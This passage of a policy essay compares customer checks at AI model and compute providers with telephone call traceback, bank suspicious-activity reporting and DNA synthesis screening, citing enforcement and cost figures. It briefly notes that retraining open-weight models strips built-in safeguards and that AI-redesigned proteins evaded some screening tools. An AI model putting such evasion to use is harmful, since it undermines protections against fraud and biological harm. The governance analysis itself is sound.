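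Like originating carriers, AI resellers earn more when their customers send more traffic, while other people lose money to the scams. A model provider has more reason to check its customers, because it earns little from one scammer, could lose a lot from a scandal, and is itself the victim when a customer distills its model. A compute provider has less reason, because a customer who lies when renting 2,000 chips pays as much as an honest one.

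The most important difference may be the type of harm. Suppose half of all traces reach the caller. If a campaign makes a million calls over many separate routes, investigators can trace ten of them and have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of reaching the caller at least once. Someone who needs a model's help only once, to attack a power station or make a pathogen, gives investigators one chance, which may come after the damage. In such cases, the provider has to check the customer and the request before the model helps.

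The FCC can also disconnect a carrier that won't help trace calls, but no regulator has that power over an AI company. The June order on Fable 5 concerned who could use the model, not whether Anthropic helped investigators. The US government has some leverage over compute providers through export licences for chips, mainly where the data centres are abroad.

### The record of the banks

The FCC based its proposed customer checks partly on banking. In a draft of its April 2026 notice, it wrote that the information banks gather to prevent money laundering provides "a good model for our work". Banks resemble model providers in that they hold the customer's account and see each transaction, so they can notice when behaviour changes.

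Banks and other financial companies must report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they filed 4.8 million such reports that year, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 335,000 companies and other filers are in the system.

These reports seem to be more useful for supporting investigations than for starting them. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year began with a report, but 88.6% had a main suspect connected with a report that someone had filed.

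Critics think this is a poor return. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, compares an estimated compliance cost of $59 billion a year with about 275 investigations. The 275 is an estimate of only the IRS investigations that began with a suspicious-activity report. It excludes the FBI, which arrested 5,957 people connected with filings, though FinCEN doesn't say how many of those cases began with a filing. The cost figure is also uncertain because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. Egan and Heim cite the same company's estimate of $40.7 billion for 2022.

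Anthony also recounts that the FBI told a former FinCEN director the data was useful for finding a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony compares this to a phone book. But investigators lack a verified name and address when they trace misuse to an AI account that someone opened with an email address.

Cash transaction reports are less useful. regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) summarises a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Law enforcement looked at about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. Doing so would have raised it to $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90%. A fixed threshold for computing power would instead catch too few customers as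 training became more efficient.

The authorities appear to stop very little criminal money. UN News (2011) reported that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that governments were seizing or freezing much less than 1% of illicit money flows. A decade later, Rob Wainwright, a former head of the European police agency Europol, put the share of criminal profits seized at around 1%, according to AML Intelligence's *We have a big problem, a very big problem* (2021). *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, published by the free-market think tank ECAEF, cites Ronald Pol's estimate that anti-money laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances.

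All these figures are rough, and seizures don't measure deterrence. Some criminals presumably give up, or pay more to move their money, because banks ask questions. Still, the system has had decades to improve and costs tens of billions of dollars a year, yet it hasn't produced good evidence that it stops much crime.

Tracing individual payments has worked better. FinCEN runs a programme that tries to recover stolen money soon after a fraud. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it. FinCEN's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million to victims, about 26% of the total. These cases are unusual because somebody noticed the theft early enough to act. But they resemble traceback much more than general reporting does, since an investigator starts with one victim and one transaction.

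Police can also ask FinCEN to send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions, which then check their records. In fiscal 2025, 1,065 requests covering 6,883 suspects produced 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect. A similar search across AI providers would be very useful to investigators, but it would have to use a passage of text instead of a name, and it would fail if the scammer had rewritten the passage or the provider had deleted its copy.

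Another rule lets more than 7,200 registered institutions share information directly with one another, but only about 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mention such sharing. So legal permission alone may not lead AI companies to share much either.

The cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) falls more heavily on smaller banks. According to regreport.info's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), the GAO examined 11 banks and found that identity checks took up 29% of their compliance costs and reporting another 28%. An AI company could automate much of this work, but it could also generate far more reports. If Anthropic had filed a report on each of the 11.4 million accounts it banned in the first half of 2026, its total for those six months would have been more than twice the number of suspicious activity reports that the whole American financial system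 files in a year.

### The record of the DNA makers

Some companies make DNA to order from a genetic sequence that a researcher sends them. Most orders are for harmless purposes such as developing vaccines, but someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus.

Responsible companies therefore check both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff try to establish whether the customer belongs to a real laboratory and has a good reason to want the sequence. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) describes a growing consensus that every customer should face a basic identity check and only those ordering dangerous sequences should face further checks.

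DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a small piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026). In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automated check, but critics said it would be less effective than existing methods, and its backers withdrew it within months. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, suggests that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022), so a buyer who wants to avoid checks can still look for a supplier outside the group.

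The software does well on undisguised orders. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports a blinded test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and had an overall accuracy above 97%.

Disguised orders are harder to catch. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply altered pieces of DNA from which a laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. The consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This is a reasonable defence of the customer checks, since the laboratories were real, but it also means the companies relied heavily on a trusted name. Someone who had broken into a laboratory's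 account could have ordered under the same name.

In 2025 researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations showed that AI could also redesign harmful proteins so that some screening tools missed them. They helped develop a patch, after which the tools missed 3% of the malicious orders. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four patched tools on shorter fragments. Two reliably detected fragments only 50 letters long, and upgraded versions of the others did better. Horvitz still sees an urgent need for other methods. A 3% miss rate is more worrying here than in spam filtering, because a single order could contribute to an epidemic.

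Epstein and colleagues report that some people consider the screening requirements largely for show, because research institutions already supervise the laboratories that use this DNA. Published tests of screening software can't settle the question, because they measure what the software catches, not how many attacks it prevents.

Resellers are a weak point here too. Consortium members agree not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless it identifies the final user. But Carter and colleagues find that checks on resellers are the least developed part of the system, and that the forms they studied rely on resellers to volunteer that they are buying for someone else. Many customers also write only "research purposes" when asked why they want a sequence.

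Checking whether a customer is legitimate costs about £0.95 per gene-length order of synthetic DNA, according to a figure cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Pálya and colleagues, 2026). Carter and colleagues report that AI tools can match human experts at roughly a tenth of the cost. Even a tenth would be too much to spend on every chatbot request, since many cost a fraction of a penny to answer. A model provider would have to check each customer once and use cheaper software to screen individual requests.

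The US government strengthened DNA screening on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the screening software and the suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so NTI wants Congress to extend it.

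AI companies face no comparable outside test of their customer checks. The government could create one without a general licensing law by buying AI services only from providers that pass. This would pressure large providers that want federal contracts, but not anonymous resellers.

### Which comparison fits which customer?

Banks are the best comparison for a model provider's relationship with its ordinary account holders. Like a bank, the provider has a continuing relationship with each customer and can see what they do. If the banks' experience is a guide, the provider should expect a great many alerts and few important discoveries. Its identity records would help most after someone else had found a suspect.

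Resellers and app companies need something closer to telephone traceback, because the provider can't see who is behind them.

Customers who want models with fewer restrictions on hacking or biology are more like people ordering dangerous DNA than telephone customers. They are few enough to examine individually, many have a good reason, and one bad decision could do great harm. OpenAI's Red tier already works somewhat like this.

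Compute providers need different approaches for large and small customers. A company renting thousands of chips resembles a bank's large corporate customer, and the main question is who owns the company. Someone renting one server is more like a telephone customer, because the provider often learns of abuse only when a victim reports an IP address and a time.

### The case that none fits

Some researchers doubt that any of these systems can be copied. Ansari cites Alexander's argument that governing AI through a few large companies is partly obsolete because people can run capable open-weight models in so many other places. Gomes, whom Ansari also cites, argues that restricting access to such models without controlling hardware only moves the risk.

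A scam call has to cross the telephone network, and most people who want a gene have to order it from a manufacturer, but someone with a downloaded model and a suitable computer doesn't need any company's help. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are a partial equivalent. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse jobs that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. A similar restriction built into an open-weight model wouldn't last long, because users can retrain the model. Ansari finds that such retraining removes built-in safeguards, although controls on the platform that hosts the model can survive.

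Another objection is that even when a model stays on a company's servers, the provider can read every word of a message and still not know whether it is fraudulent. A polite email asking a customer to pay an invoice, for example, may be either fraud or ordinary business. Nobody can therefore draw up a list of sentences that deserve a closer look, as experts can for genetic sequences.

These are good reasons not to expect customer checks to stop most AI-written fraud, but they are less persuasive for the most capable models and for large open-weight ones, which most people can't use without an account or a rented machine. Banks have a similar gap because criminals can use cash, yet investigators and other authorised users still searched FinCEN's records nearly 64 million times in fiscal 2025.
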